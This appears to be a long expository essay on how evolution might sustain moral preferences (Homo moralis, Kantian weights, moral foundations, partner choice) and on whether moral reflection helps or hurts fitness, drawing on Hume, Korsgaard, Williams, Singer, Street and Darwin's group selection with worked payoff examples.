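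Even very rare information about preferences can be enough to upset selfish behaviour. Suppose two people see each other's preferences completely in only 1% of encounters. In a population of defectors, rare mutants who cooperate when they see that they have met their own kind, and defect otherwise, can invade because they earn 3 when they recognise each other and never do worse than the defectors. But frequent signals don't help if they reveal almost nothing. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that when every encounter comes with a signal that barely distinguishes one preference from another, any outcome in which each player would do strictly worse by switching alone remains stable, including mutual defection.

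This follows from Gauthier's formula. With complete information, however rare, mutants never mistake a defector for a fellow cooperator, so q = 0 and they spread whatever their share of the population. A vague signal makes q nearly as large as p. Since almost everyone the mutants meet is a defector, most of those who look like cooperators are defectors too. Whether conscience can spread from a small share therefore depends less on how often people can read each other than on how often they are wrong when they think they can.

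### Homo moralis

Moral preferences can also survive when nobody can see them, provided that agents meet their own type more often than chance would have it. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, consider agents whose preferences are private. They ask which preferences resist invasion, and arrive at a compromise between self-interest and a form of Kant's question about what would happen if everyone did the same. If π(x, y) is the payoff of someone who plays x against a partner who plays y, an agent they call *Homo moralis* maximizes

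(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The expression π(x, x) is the agent's payoff if its partner did the same thing. The Kantian weight κ runs from 0 to 1. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) calls the agent at κ = 0 *Homo economicus*, who cares only about its own payoff, and the agent at κ = 1 *Homo kantiensis*, who does what would be best if everyone did it.

In the donation game, cooperating lowers π(x, y) by c and raises π(x, x) by b − c, so *Homo moralis* gains (1 − κ)(−c) + κ(b − c) = κb − c in satisfaction from cooperating. It cooperates when κ exceeds c/b, which is 1/4 in a game with b = 4 and c = 1.

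In the working-paper version, Alger and Weibull state that the stable κ "equals the index of assortativity", which is the share r of encounters in which assortment matches an agent with its own type. To see why, suppose that nearly everyone plays x and a rare mutant plays y. The mutant meets its own type in a fraction r of encounters and ordinary agents in the rest, so it earns (1 − r)π(y, x) + rπ(y, y). An agent with κ = r tries to maximize this same payoff. If the ordinary agents already play the strategy that maximizes it, no mutant can earn more than they do.

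With κ = r, the condition for cooperating becomes rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. In *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (2023), Alger acknowledges that biologists will recognize the rule in these results. She argues that the economists' work still adds something, because they ask which of all possible preferences would be stable and what happens when a game has several equilibria.

A game with more than two options shows why too much morality fails as well as too little. Suppose that each person chooses an amount of help x, which costs x²/2 and gives the partner 4x. *Homo moralis* gives 4κ. With r = 1/4, the stable κ is also 1/4, so people give 1 each and earn 3.5. The payoffs of rare mutants among them are:

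| Mutant gives | Mutant earns | Others earn |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3 | 3.5 |
| **1** | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **2** | 3 | 3.5 |
| **4** | −1 | 3.5 |

If everyone were a complete Kantian, they would all give 4 and earn 8 each, more than twice what they earn at the level of morality that evolution produces here. But a selfish mutant among them would earn 12, so selection leads instead to the level of morality that mutants can't exploit.

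Under random encounters r is zero, so the stable agent is *Homo economicus*. In a later review, Alger and Weibull (2019) conclude that evolution favours *Homo economicus* only when preferences are private and the population is so large and well mixed that people with rare mutant preferences almost never meet. If they meet more often, for example because families stay in one place, a Kantian concern does better. If everyone can see everyone's preferences, *Homo economicus* is evolutionarily unstable in virtually every game.

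The result may not be general. It assumes a fixed degree of assortment, and Avataneo and colleagues cite work by Jonathan Newton showing that it may not hold when assortment evolves. They also cite Aslihan Akdeniz, Christopher Graser and Matthijs van Veelen, who find that if agents can randomize between actions, altruism does at least as well as Kantian morality. An altruist gives some weight to the partner's actual payoff instead of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. In the donation game, an altruist behaves the same way as *Homo moralis*, because someone who values a partner's gain at a quarter of her own also starts to cooperate when b reaches 4c.

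Kantian reasoning and concern for the total can lead to different choices when two people need to do different things. Suppose two traders share a cart. If one drives and the other loads, the driver gets 4 and the loader gets 2. If both choose the same job, each gets only 1. A complete Kantian who asks "What if everyone did this?" has no reason to prefer driving or loading, since both would be equally bad. The best rule that both could follow independently is to pick at random, which gives each an average of 2. A partner who cared about the total would take whichever job was free, and the pair would get 6 instead of an average of 4.

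Researchers also disagree about how well *Homo moralis* describes people. Alger and Weibull say its behaviour matches what experimenters observe in many laboratory games. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* replies that if payoffs are amounts of money, *Homo moralis* still cares only about monetary outcomes, so it can't explain some regularities in those experiments.

### Several kinds of morality

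*Homo moralis* has only one moral quality, which varies in degree. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues describe human morality as resting on five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Avataneo and colleagues ask whether evolution could sustain all five. In their model, people pair up at random, see each other's moral principles and play a game with two actions. A moral principle adds a bonus to some outcomes, which affects what people choose but doesn't count toward their fitness.

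The definitions are simple enough to apply to the donation game:

| Principle | What the bonus rewards | With a cooperator | With a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Care** | Making the partner as well off as possible | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Fairness** | Making the two payoffs as equal as possible | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Loyalty** | Helping a partner who does the right thing, and hurting one who doesn't | Cooperate | Defect |
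| **Authority** | Coming out as far ahead of the partner as possible | Defect | Defect |
| **Sanctity** | Doing what would be best if both did it | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The right thing here means the action that would give the highest total if both people chose it, so sanctity is the principle most similar to *Homo moralis*. In a prisoner's dilemma, every principle except authority can be stable. Each of the five is stable in some game, and either fairness with sanctity or care with loyalty is enough to produce almost all the stable preferences in games of this size. Almost every game has at least two stable principles, so people with different moralities can coexist without either group gaining on the other.

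Their analysis also limits how strong a useful moral principle can be. In the donation game, the bonus for cooperating with a cooperator must be exactly 1. Defecting on a cooperator gains a person 1, so with a smaller bonus, people with the same principle would cheat each other. With a bonus of 2 and no other reward, a person would still want to cooperate with a partner who cooperated only slightly more than half the time. Such a partner would earn almost 3.5 from her, more than the 3 that people with her principle earn from each other, and would spread. Avataneo and colleagues prove more generally that a stable principle can't both improve on what self-interested players would achieve and be strong enough to override self-interest completely.

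A bonus that exactly matches the temptation in one game will be wrong in another. If the gain from cheating rises to 2, the bonus must also rise to 2. In the model, people can adjust the strength of each principle to each game, but a fixed emotion, such as a constant amount of guilt, wouldn't adjust by itself.

The results also depend on people seeing each other's principles. Avataneo and colleagues relax this assumption and find that the prisoner's dilemma still has stable moral preferences if visibility is slightly imperfect but always mutual, so that either both people see or neither does. It has no stable moral preferences if one person can see while the other can't.

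To test the model, they compare survey answers across countries. In a large market, one person's choice barely affects anyone else's payoff, so sanctity does no harm however strong it is, and care makes little difference. The model therefore predicts more sanctity and less care in more market-oriented countries, and the World Values Survey shows both patterns. The measures are loose, though. For sanctity they use an index of how far people rank things like free speech and democracy above low prices and public order, and market-oriented countries may score high on it because they are richer. For care they use a question about whether people think it important to help those living nearby.

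### When agents can leave their partners

Most of these models assign partners by chance or by a fixed degree of assortment. In an August 2026 version of their paper, Wang and Wu let agents choose their partners. A pair stays together only if neither partner could form a new pair in which both members would be better off. Partners may also agree to toss a coin to decide who does what, as long as each will want to follow the result.

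In this setting, selfish people do badly in the donation game because two of them will always defect on each other. People who care only about the total payoff can instead be exploited. In the cart game, a selfish trader can insist on driving every time while a partner who cares only about the total loads every time. The pair gets 6, the most possible, so the loader sees no reason to leave, even though she earns 2 and the driver earns 4.

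Wang and Wu find that an agent can avoid both problems if it seeks the highest total for the pair and, among the ways of reaching that total, prefers the one that gives it the most. They call this type morally constrained selfish. Two such agents who have ended up loading for others can leave, pair up and take turns, which gives each 3 on average. No type can do better on average, because no pair can produce more than 6. The ability to leave leads these agents to divide the gains fairly, even though they have no preference for fairness. The type resembles Gauthier's constrained maximizer. An agent that instead gives fixed weights to its own payoff and the total doesn't do as well. Wang and Wu say that for any such weighting, there is some game in which that agent falls behind.

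The advantage disappears in many games when types are hidden. An agent that leaves a bad partner then can't be sure that the next one shares its preferences, so it may stay. A different type, which Wang and Wu call parochial efficient, still does at least as well as any rival. It cares about the pair's total payoff only when its partner is of its own type, and it places no value on dealing with anyone else. It therefore has nothing to lose by leaving an outsider, even if the next partner turns out to be an outsider too. Agents of this type end up with each other and cooperate fully.

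These results describe arrangements that nobody wants to leave, but don't show how a population would reach them. They also assume that finding a new partner takes no effort. Parochial preferences don't always do best. Wang and Wu cite a 2026 paper by Michelle Avataneo which finds that evolution favours treating everyone alike when people are unlikely to meet the same partner again, and partiality when they are likely to.

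### Preferences without reflection

The models can be compared by what they imply for a donation game:

| Model | What agents can see | How they meet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gauthier** | Dispositions, with errors | By chance | Cooperation if recognition is good enough for the share of cooperators |
| **Frank** | Character, if they make the effort | Honest people can seek each other out | A mixture of honest people and cheats |
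| **Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya** | Everything, or nothing | By chance | Cooperation if they see everything, defection if they see nothing |
| **Alger and Weibull** | Nothing | With their own type more often, by r | Cooperation if r exceeds c/b |
| **Avataneo and colleagues** | Principles, at least nearly always | By chance | Conditional cooperation |
| **Wang and Wu** | Types, or only labels | By choice | Cooperation, among parochial agents even if types are hidden |

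None of the agents has to reflect to have its preferences. Avataneo and colleagues mention that people could inherit a moral principle, learn it in childhood because it benefits them, or copy it from successful people. Even *Homo moralis*, whose utility function contains Kant's question, never has to ask it. With r = 0.3, b = 4 and c = 1, an animal that helps by instinct does what *Homo moralis* would do.

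An agent that did stop to ask would get a lower payoff. Even a small reduction would make reflective cooperators lose to instinctive cooperators. At these values, cooperators earn rb − c = 0.2 more than defectors, so reflective cooperators would also lose to defectors if asking the question reduced their payoff by more than 0.2 each time.

Moral reflection is more useful when the right amount of help varies. In the game where people choose how much to give, suppose that each unit of help is worth 2 to the partner in half of all encounters and 6 in the other half, and that r = 1/4. A habitual giver always gives 1. A reflective agent with κ = 1/4 first considers how much good its help would do and what would happen if everyone gave as much as it did. It gives 0.5 when help is worth 2 and 1.5 when help is worth 6. A few reflective agents in a population of habitual givers would average 3.625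 per encounter, before subtracting the effort of thinking, while the habitual givers would average 3.5. Reflection is therefore an advantage in this game if the effort lowers the payoff by less than 0.125 per encounter, because reflective agents give more when help is worth more, and a quarter of their help goes to other reflective agents.

That calculation assumes that reflection doesn't change the Kantian weight. Someone who reflected might decide that it is arbitrary to give the question "What if everyone did this?" only a quarter of the weight, and give it full weight instead. She would then give 2 units of help when each is worth 2 and 6 when each is worth 6. Among the same habitual givers, she would lose 2 per encounter on average.

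## What reflection endorses, and whether it serves fitness

Someone who reflects and then gives Kant's question full weight has changed her values as well as her choice. Other people examine their values and keep them, which is called reflective endorsement. Philosophers who write about reflective endorsement are concerned with moral reflection, since the people in their examples ask what they ought to value rather than what will benefit them most. But these philosophers argue from examples instead of data, and mostly about whether morality is justified or true. The fitness calculations below illustrate what their arguments would imply.

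### Hume's test of the moral sense

David Hume thought that moral judgments come from feelings of approval and disapproval. *The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard 1992) explains that, in his view, we have these feelings when we sympathize with the people around someone and consider the effects that person's traits usually have. We still approve of a generous merchant whose gift is lost at sea, because generosity usually helps people. Since feelings aren't true or false, Hume can ask whether we have reason to be glad of our moral feelings, but not whether morality is true.

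In *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume says that the moral sense, the capacity to approve and disapprove, gains "new force" when it reflects on itself and approves of both itself and the sympathy it comes from. The person then has the same moral feelings as before, but holds them more firmly.

Passing this test isn't automatic. Korsgaard points out that Hume thought reasoning fails it, because the more we reason about whether reasoning leads to truth, the less we trust it. Francis Hutcheson, from whom she thinks Hume got the idea, had said that we can also judge the moral sense by standards other than its own approval, namely benevolence and self-interest. In the later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume asks whether people who care about their own happiness have reason to be virtuous, and answers that they almost always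 do.

Whether people still endorse their morality after reflecting on it depends on where they think it comes from. Bernard Mandeville wrote that politicians invented virtue to control people, and Korsgaard says that nobody's commitment would survive believing this. It is less clear whether commitment would survive Kitcher's account, in which conscience spread because it made our ancestors reliable coalition partners. Someone who learns this might be pleased that her conscience comes from cooperation, or disappointed that it comes from competition. If she is disappointed enough to stop keeping promises, learning the explanation has changed her fitness.

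### Endorsing a desire and endorsing a reason

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is about individual desires. A drug addict wants the drug, but he may also want his desire to stay clean to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and the addict acts against it whenever he takes the drug. Another addict may be glad of his craving. Frankfurt calls an addict a wanton if he doesn't care which of his desires moves him. A desire passes Frankfurt's test if the person wants to act on it. He then identifies with the desire, and does what he really wants when he acts on it.

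A person can endorse a bad desire as well as a good one. A merchant who cheats widows and is happy to be that sort of man has endorsed his greed, just as an honest merchant may endorse her scruples. Either may compete better without inner conflict, so this kind of endorsement gives moral agents no special advantage. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only another desire, with no obvious authority over the first.

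Korsgaard, who published a longer version of her lectures in 1996, tries to explain where that authority comes from. She thinks a person can step back from any impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. It is a reason if the person could will the maxim of acting on it, meaning the act together with its purpose, as a law. In an example she takes from Plato, someone refuses to return a borrowed weapon. His maxim is bad if he refuses because he wants to keep the weapon, but good if he refuses because the owner has gone mad.

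An agent who has endorsed a law in this way is bound by it, and feels guilt and regret if she breaks it. The law expresses the agent's practical identity, Korsgaard's term for the description under which a person values herself, such as mother, doctor or citizen. Some obligations matter so much to this identity that the agent would rather die than violate them. A partner could rely on such a person, but she would also keep her word no matter how much she lost by it.

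Korsgaard acknowledges that this argument doesn't yet lead to morality. An egoist also follows a law, one that covers only his own interests. To reach moral obligation, a person has to think of herself as a member of a community of all rational beings. In a passage quoted by Philosophy News from the 1996 book, she argues that people must value their own humanity, because it is the source of all their reasons, and that human beings are therefore valuable. An egoist might accept that he must value his own humanity and still ask why he must value anyone else's. If he can refuse to value theirs without contradiction, reflective agents could end up with either selfish or moral values.

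Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, raises the prior question of why the reflective self has to decide anything instead of just watching what the unreflective self does. An agent whose reflective self only watched would lose time to reflection and behave exactly as before. The grain trader would be in this position if, as Haidt suggests, her intuition had already settled what she would do.

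### Moral judgment as a guard against temptation

Richard Joyce argues in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) that moral judgment can help people act in their own long-term interest. Someone may know that honesty will benefit him over the years and still take the money in front of him. If he believes that taking it would be wrong as well as unwise, he is less likely to bargain with himself about it.

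The advantage can be large. Suppose two agents play donation games with b = 4 and c = 1, and their partnership continues after each round with probability 0.8 unless someone defects, which ends it. With a reliable partner, an agent that always cooperates earns 15 on average, while one that defects in a tenth of rounds earns about 11.1. A moral conviction that prevented these defections would be worth almost 4 per partnership. But if it also made the agent cooperate with strangers who never repay it, the agent would lose 1 each time. The conviction would raise fitness only if the agent met fewer than four such strangers for every partnership.

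Joyce argues that moral belief guards against temptation more reliably than a liking for other people, because inclinations come and go, while a moral requirement seems to apply whatever one feels like doing. This makes the protection vulnerable to reflection, since a person who asks why the requirement applies may find no satisfying answer. Joyce doubts that moral beliefs are justified. In an earlier book, he suggested that people who had stopped believing in morality could go on thinking in moral terms, as a useful fiction. That may work ordinarily, but someone facing a strong temptation has a clear motive to remember that it is a fiction.

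Endorsement could strengthen the guard in people who find reasons they accept. It could also reduce the loss to strangers, if people conclude that they owe more to partners than to those who exploit them. But Joyce's argument is about the benefits of making moral judgments, and doesn't show that reflecting on them adds anything.

### The knave and the lawyer

Hume imagines a sensible knave who generally keeps the rules of honesty but breaks them whenever he can profit without much harm to society. The knave accepts honesty as a policy but asks why he should follow it in these exceptional cases.

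Hume admits that he may not convince anyone who finds the knave's reasoning attractive. He says that honest people value peace of mind and a satisfactory view of their own conduct more than money. They also enjoy watching knaves go too far and get caught. Hume adds that even a knave who is never caught has given up his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

Korsgaard defends Hume against the objection that the knave feels no disgust at dishonesty, and so doesn't need to be honest to have peace of mind. She points to Hume's theory of sympathy, on which other people's feelings are contagious. Unless the knave is very hardened, he will dislike himself simply because he knows that others would dislike him if they found out, whether or not he thinks they would be right.

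Even if this makes knaves miserable, unhappy people can still outcompete happy ones. Only the danger of getting caught has a direct effect on fitness here. In the partnership that earns 15 on average, a successful cheat adds 1, and a discovered one loses the 12 that the remaining rounds would have brought. Cheating therefore pays only if the partner notices less than one cheat in twelve. (The knave is also a threat to the constrained maximizers of Gauthier, who have to recognize him to be safe.)

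Hume's honest man could fall behind his competitors even if nobody cheats him, because he is content. Hume thinks that such a man will prefer conversation, study, health and the beauties of nature to luxury, and will notice how little money he needs. A merchant who came to agree might live better and close his shop at noon. If success means a growing share of trade, endorsing honesty has reduced his fitness.

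Korsgaard describes a more sympathetic knave. A lawyer has a rich client who died and left his money to medical research, but she finds a newer, valid will that leaves it all to a worthless nephew. She could suppress the new will without anyone knowing. She disapproves of doing so, and as a student of Hume she knows that she disapproves because acts of this kind usually damage the system of justice. But this particular act wouldn't, and it would pay for research. Her disapproval starts to seem irrational to her, and she would get rid of it if she could.

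The lawyer is reflecting morally, since none of the money would go to her. But clients hire lawyers to carry out their wills, and few would choose one who might suppress a will after the client died. If clients could tell how she reasoned, she would lose business for the same reason that people distrust a partner who would sacrifice a friend for the greater good. If she kept her reasoning secret, she would gain nothing by suppressing the will and lose only the time she spent on it.

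Korsgaard answers that the lawyer stopped reflecting too soon. The lawyer set aside her disapproval because it was only a feeling produced by a general rule, but her wish to do what is useful is also only an inclination, and she should ask whether it gives her a reason to act. On Korsgaard's account, this question leads to Kant's test of whether she could will her plan as a law for all lawyers. The plan would probably fail, because if lawyers destroyed wills they disliked, nobody would trust a lawyer with a will. In this case, more reflection would lead her back to the rule that clients want her to follow.

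### When reflection destroys ethical knowledge

Bernard Williams claims in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. This knowledge involves what he calls thick concepts, such as cowardice, brutality and gratitude, which both describe and evaluate an action. Only an act motivated by fear can be cowardly, and calling it cowardly suggests that it shouldn't be done. People who share such a concept can use it correctly or incorrectly, so it seems natural to say they know which acts are cowardly.

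As Korsgaard presents his argument, Williams thinks reflection works differently in science than in ethics. People see colours because of the kind of eyes they have, but physics explains colour vision in terms of wavelengths, and this explanation gives us reason to trust what we see. Williams doubts that ethics has a similar explanation. He suggests we think of a society's values as a place people live in. Outsiders can ask whether it is a good place for human beings, but not whether its concepts match some moral reality.

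Suppose a knight believes that he will be dishonoured unless he fights a man who has insulted him. He is right about what honour requires in his society and about what will happen to his reputation. If he meets people who live well without duels, he may stop believing that honour matters in this way. He would then lose something he knew because he had stopped thinking in terms of that kind of honour, not because he had discovered that refusing a duel is honourable.

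Whether a man gains by refusing to duel depends on how many others have changed their minds. Suppose the risk of fighting is equivalent to losing 2 points, and a man who refuses loses 3 points multiplied by the share of his neighbours who still respect duelling. When 90% of them do, he loses 2.7 points by refusing, so an early doubter does worse than the men who fight. Refusing becomes the better choice once the share falls below two thirds. After everyone has given up duelling, each man is 2 points better off than when they all fought. Reflection can therefore hurt the first people to change their minds and still benefit their society if enough others follow.

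Losing a concept also doesn't have to weaken moral commitment in general. Korsgaard's example is the decline of "masculine" and "feminine" as ideals. People who reject these ideals usually object that they stunt people's lives, rather than that they are false, and the value behind that objection is often one they hold very firmly. Williams allows that reflection could support a way of life by showing that people flourish in it. But flourishing is no closer to fitness than happiness is. People may live longer and more satisfying lives in a society where they have fewer children.

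### Widening the circle of concern

Values can also drift because people take their own reasons seriously. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer argues that concern for others began with relatives and with neighbours who could return a favour. Once people could talk, they had to justify their conduct to their group with reasons that others could accept, and "because it benefits me" doesn't persuade anyone else. Someone who accepts that her interests count no more than her neighbour's can then ask why her group's interests should count for more than another group's. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that may carry people further than they intended to go.

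The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar argument from self-awareness. A person who learns that evolution has inclined her to favour her own group can decide that the favouritism is unwarranted and adopt a more equal view.

She may pay for it. Suppose that within the group, assortment is r = 0.3, so at b = 4 and c = 1 a helper earns 0.2 more per encounter than a defector. Outsiders are no more likely than chance to be helpers, and never return a favour, so helping them reduces her payoff by 1 compared with a defector's. If a fraction f of her encounters are with outsiders, her overall advantage is

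0.2(1 − f) − f = 0.2 − 1.2f.

This is negative once more than a sixth of her encounters are with outsiders. Even below that share, she does worse than someone who helps only group members. If outsiders reciprocate, widening the circle to include future trading partners can raise fitness, because an outsider who becomes a reliable partner for an average of five rounds is worth 15 to her. But Singer extends his argument beyond people who can repay, to animals.

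According to Singer, selection hasn't removed moral reasoning, even though it can lead people to give so much away, because reasoning is useful for many other things. A person who can follow an argument about crops or weapons can follow one about strangers too. This explanation works only as long as the two abilities come together. If some people reasoned just as well about everything else but were unmoved by arguments about strangers, they would keep the benefits of reasoning without giving so much away, and selection would favour them. Haidt's evidence that people invent reasons for what they already feel suggests that many of us are at least partly like this.

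### What evolution leaves for reflection to work with

Sharon Street thinks that evolution has influenced our values so deeply that reflection can't be independent of it. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she challenges moral realists, who believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. Parents who felt they had reason to care for their children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not the feeling matched a moral truth. If selection had no connection with moral truth, it would be a coincidence if our values were correct. If realists say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths, they are making a scientific claim. Street argues that a better explanation is that certain values made people behave in ways that led to more offspring, which doesn't require the values to be true.

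Arguments like this are called evolutionary debunking arguments. Street rejects realism rather than concluding that all our values are mistaken. She thinks that what is valuable depends on our evaluative attitudes.

Even if she is right, values that raised fitness among hunter-gatherers may lower it today. A parent's devotion to each child once helped keep children alive. Where nearly all children survive, the same devotion may lead parents to have only one and pay for a good school. Parents don't have to reflect on their values for this to happen, because the change is in their circumstances.

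William FitzPatrick defends moral realism by arguing that people can think about morality much as they think about mathematics. People have trained their minds to understand higher-dimensional geometry, though nobody supposes that selection favoured ancestors who understood it. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, quotes FitzPatrick's example of the Taliban's treatment of girls. People who condemn this treatment can explain that it is cruel and unjust and deprives the girls of important human goods. FitzPatrick thinks they believe it is wrong because they have recognized the features that make it wrong.

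If moral reflection follows its own standards, people have no reason to expect its conclusions to raise their fitness, except by luck or where those standards favour cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who believe that we should impoverish ourselves and have fewer children to help distant strangers, or that we should stop having children altogether. It argues that it is hard to see how a distorting influence from evolution could have produced these beliefs.

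McKay replies that people can't work out by reflecting whether an action is wrong without some prior idea of what makes actions wrong, and he thinks evolution has shaped this idea. FitzPatrick might say that people learn from emotional experience, with the right training. McKay asks how they could tell which training is right without relying on the intuitions that are in doubt. He compares them to a scientist whose assistants have given him inaccurate data. The scientist can't make the data accurate, however carefully he reflects on it.

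McKay thinks this problem doesn't apply to mathematics, because our ancestors did better if their simplest beliefs about numbers and causes were true. He doesn't think the truth of moral beliefs made a similar difference.

McKay accepts that people may be able to gain some distance from their evolved intuitions by revising them, but says that this doesn't make them independent. Independence matters a great deal for moral truth, but distance may be enough to affect fitness. Suppose a woman feels distress when a baby cries, which helps her raise her own. She concludes that what distresses her is suffering, that a stranger's baby suffers just as much, and that she ought to help it. She gives away the money she would have spent on a second child. Her reasoning started from an evolved feeling, but she still has fewer children. The belief in limiting one's family is therefore less of a puzzle for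 Street and McKay than the encyclopedia suggests, because evolution can supply the starting point without favouring the conclusion.

Russ Shafer-Landau has tried to support moral realism by looking for moral beliefs that bring no evolutionary advantage, since selection probably didn't produce them. McKay reports his example as the belief that all people have equal moral value. McKay answers that ideas can also spread by winning adherents, and that belief in equal access to education and property may have spread because it makes societies richer. He adds that the belief that contraception is wrong can spread through larger families, and that belief in a duty to impose one's way of life on others can spread through conquest. These suggestions are plausible but aren't measurements. They still show that a belief that lowers its holders' fertility may have another kind of advantage, and that a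 belief may succeed only because it raises fertility.

### Inclusive morality and secure survival

Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that people have both tribal and inclusive tendencies, and that circumstances determine which are active, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Signs that outsiders bring disease, compete for resources or threaten the group's cohesion make people more tribal. Where there are few such signs, inclusive morality can flourish. Buchanan and Powell therefore argue that some people misdescribe what evolved when they conclude from evolutionary accounts of morality that selection among small, hostile groups left us with tribal instincts, so concern for outsiders can never last.

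On this account, people who extend moral concern to more people when survival is secure are responding as their ancestors did when outsiders were safe to deal with. The response could raise fitness, because exchanging goods and help with peaceful outsiders is valuable. But inclusive morality might also flourish in secure conditions because a rich and safe society may tolerate losses that would have ruined a band of hunter-gatherers. Evidence that secure people are more inclusive wouldn't distinguish these explanations. One would also have to know whether inclusive people did better than tribal people in the same society.

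Buchanan and Powell warn that politicians can set off tribal responses by inventing threats, so reflection may be an advantage. Suppose nine in ten groups of outsiders are peaceful. Someone gains 3 by dealing with a peaceful group, loses 3 by dealing with a hostile one, and gets nothing by avoiding a group. If he deals with every group, he earns 2.4 on average. If he avoids only the hostile ones, he earns 2.7. But if false alarms also scare him away from a fifth of the peaceful groups, he earns only 2.16, less than he would by ignoring every alarm.

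A firm commitment to treating outsiders as equals can therefore help when threats are rare and false alarms are common, but not when half of all groups are hostile. In that case, someone who always deals with outsiders earns nothing, while someone who reacts to every alarm, including the false ones, still earns 1.2. Reflection would be most useful for checking whether an alarm is real, but that is a factual question that a strategic deliberator would also want answered.

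### A smaller family

The woman who gave up a second child for the sake of strangers may persuade others to do the same. Suppose that 10 couples in 100 share her view and have one child each, while the other 90 have two. If children take their parents' view, 10 of the 190 children will hold it, and its share falls from 10% to about 5%. Keeping the share at 10% takes 9 converts among the other couples' 180 children, or 0.9 for each couple that holds the view. In general, if the share is x, each of these couples must convert an average of 1 − x children of other couples. If they convert more, the view spreads even though they have half as many children as everyone else.

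They might manage it just by being admired. If they spend part of what they save on themselves, they might also look prosperous, and neighbours might copy them without accepting their reasons. Those neighbours would have small families too, but might give nothing to strangers. An observer who counted only family sizes would conclude that the moral view was spreading, when most of what had spread was a comfortable way of life.

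If everyone accepted the view, it would have succeeded completely in the competition for adherents, but the population would halve with each generation.

Selection could also make people harder to persuade. If some families are less easily persuaded to have fewer children, and the difference is heritable, then those families will have more descendants, and each generation will contain more people who are unmoved by the argument for smaller families. But genetic change of this kind takes many generations, and people can change their minds much faster. For a long time, the view's success could depend much more on how convincing people find it than on how many children its holders have.

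## Competition between groups and in markets

Someone who dies defending her neighbours may leave even fewer descendants than someone who limits her family for the sake of strangers. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin doubted that natural selection within a tribe could favour people who risk their lives for others, because the bravest men would die in larger numbers than the rest. He thought a high standard of morality gave a man "a slight or no advantage" over others in his tribe, but gave the tribe "an immense advantage" over its rivals.

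### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Both parts of Darwin's claim can be true at once. Suppose that one group of 100 people has 80 cooperators and another group of 100 has 20. Each person has 10 offspring plus 5 times the share of cooperators in their group, but cooperators have 1 fewer. Offspring take after their parents.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
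| **Cooperators at the start** | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| **Offspring per cooperator** | 13 | 10 | 12.4 |
| **Offspring per defector** | 14 | 11 | 11.6 |
| **Cooperators in the next generation** | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

Cooperators' share falls within each group but rises in the whole population, because the first group grows faster and most cooperators live in it. The average cooperator's group is 68% cooperators, while the average defector's is 32%. This difference of 0.36, a measure of assortment, gives each cooperator an average of 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 more offspring than a defector, while cooperating reduces a cooperator's offspring by only 1.

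The gain lasts only while the difference stays above 1/5. If the two groups keep growing separately, the overall share of cooperators peaks at 59% after eight generations and is below 50% again after eighteen. By then 97% of people live in what began as the more cooperative group, and about half of them defect. Migration also narrows the difference. If 15 random people from each group had swapped places at the start, the groups would have contained 71 and 29 cooperators, and the overall share would have fallen at once.

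The more cooperative group also needs room to grow. If food limits each group to 100 people, the overall share of cooperators drops to 48.7% in the first generation. Cooperators keep gaining only if new differences between groups keep arising, for example because friends stay together when a group splits, or because cooperative groups settle the land of collapsed groups.

Biologists disagree about how often this happens. George Williams argued in 1966 that selection between groups is usually weak, because generations of individuals pass much faster than groups form and die out. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson defended group selection in 1998. Biologists also disagree about whether group selection is a separate process. Lahti and Weinstein, in *The better angels of our nature*, prefer to describe everything in terms of individuals, whose fitness depends heavily on whether their group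 survives. They point out that even defenders of group selection accept that it reduces to a single mechanism, and that people belong to many overlapping groups.

In the example, the two descriptions give the same answer. One is that the first group outgrew the second, and the other is that the average cooperator had 12.4 offspring and the average defector 11.6. Among real groups, which type gains ground depends on how much the groups differ and how long they stay different.

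### What reflection adds to inherited cooperation

The cooperators in the example never reflect. Darwin suggested that as people's foresight improved, each would learn that those who help others usually receive help in return. This is strategic deliberation. Darwin called it a "low motive", but he thought the habit of helping would also strengthen sympathy. He considered praise and blame much more powerful influences. He thought a man who risked his life for glory might do more good by inspiring others than by having children who took after him.

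Philip Kitcher gives moral reflection a larger role. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that our ancestors were altruistic enough to live together but not reliably enough to do so peacefully, so they had to spend much of their time patching up quarrels. He thinks ethics began when the members of small bands discussed, on roughly equal terms, which rules would prevent the worst lapses, which he calls altruism failures. Later generations revised the rules as new problems arose. No record of the first discussions survives, so this part of his account is a reconstruction.

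An agreed rule can remove the disadvantage that cooperators have within their group. Suppose the first group in the example denies defectors a share of the meat, and each defector has 2 fewer offspring as a result. Defectors then have 12 offspring each and cooperators have 13, so the share of cooperators rises from 80% to 81.3% instead of falling. Somebody still has to enforce the rule, and people who leave this to others gain a little. But if enforcing the rule takes less effort than cooperating, the temptation to leave enforcement to others is smaller than the original temptation to defect.

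Darwin remarked that when one man invents a better snare, the others copy it out of self-interest, and the whole tribe benefits. They have no such reason to copy a man who risks his life for them. But they may have a self-interested reason to support a moral rule that binds everyone, much as they do to copy the snare.

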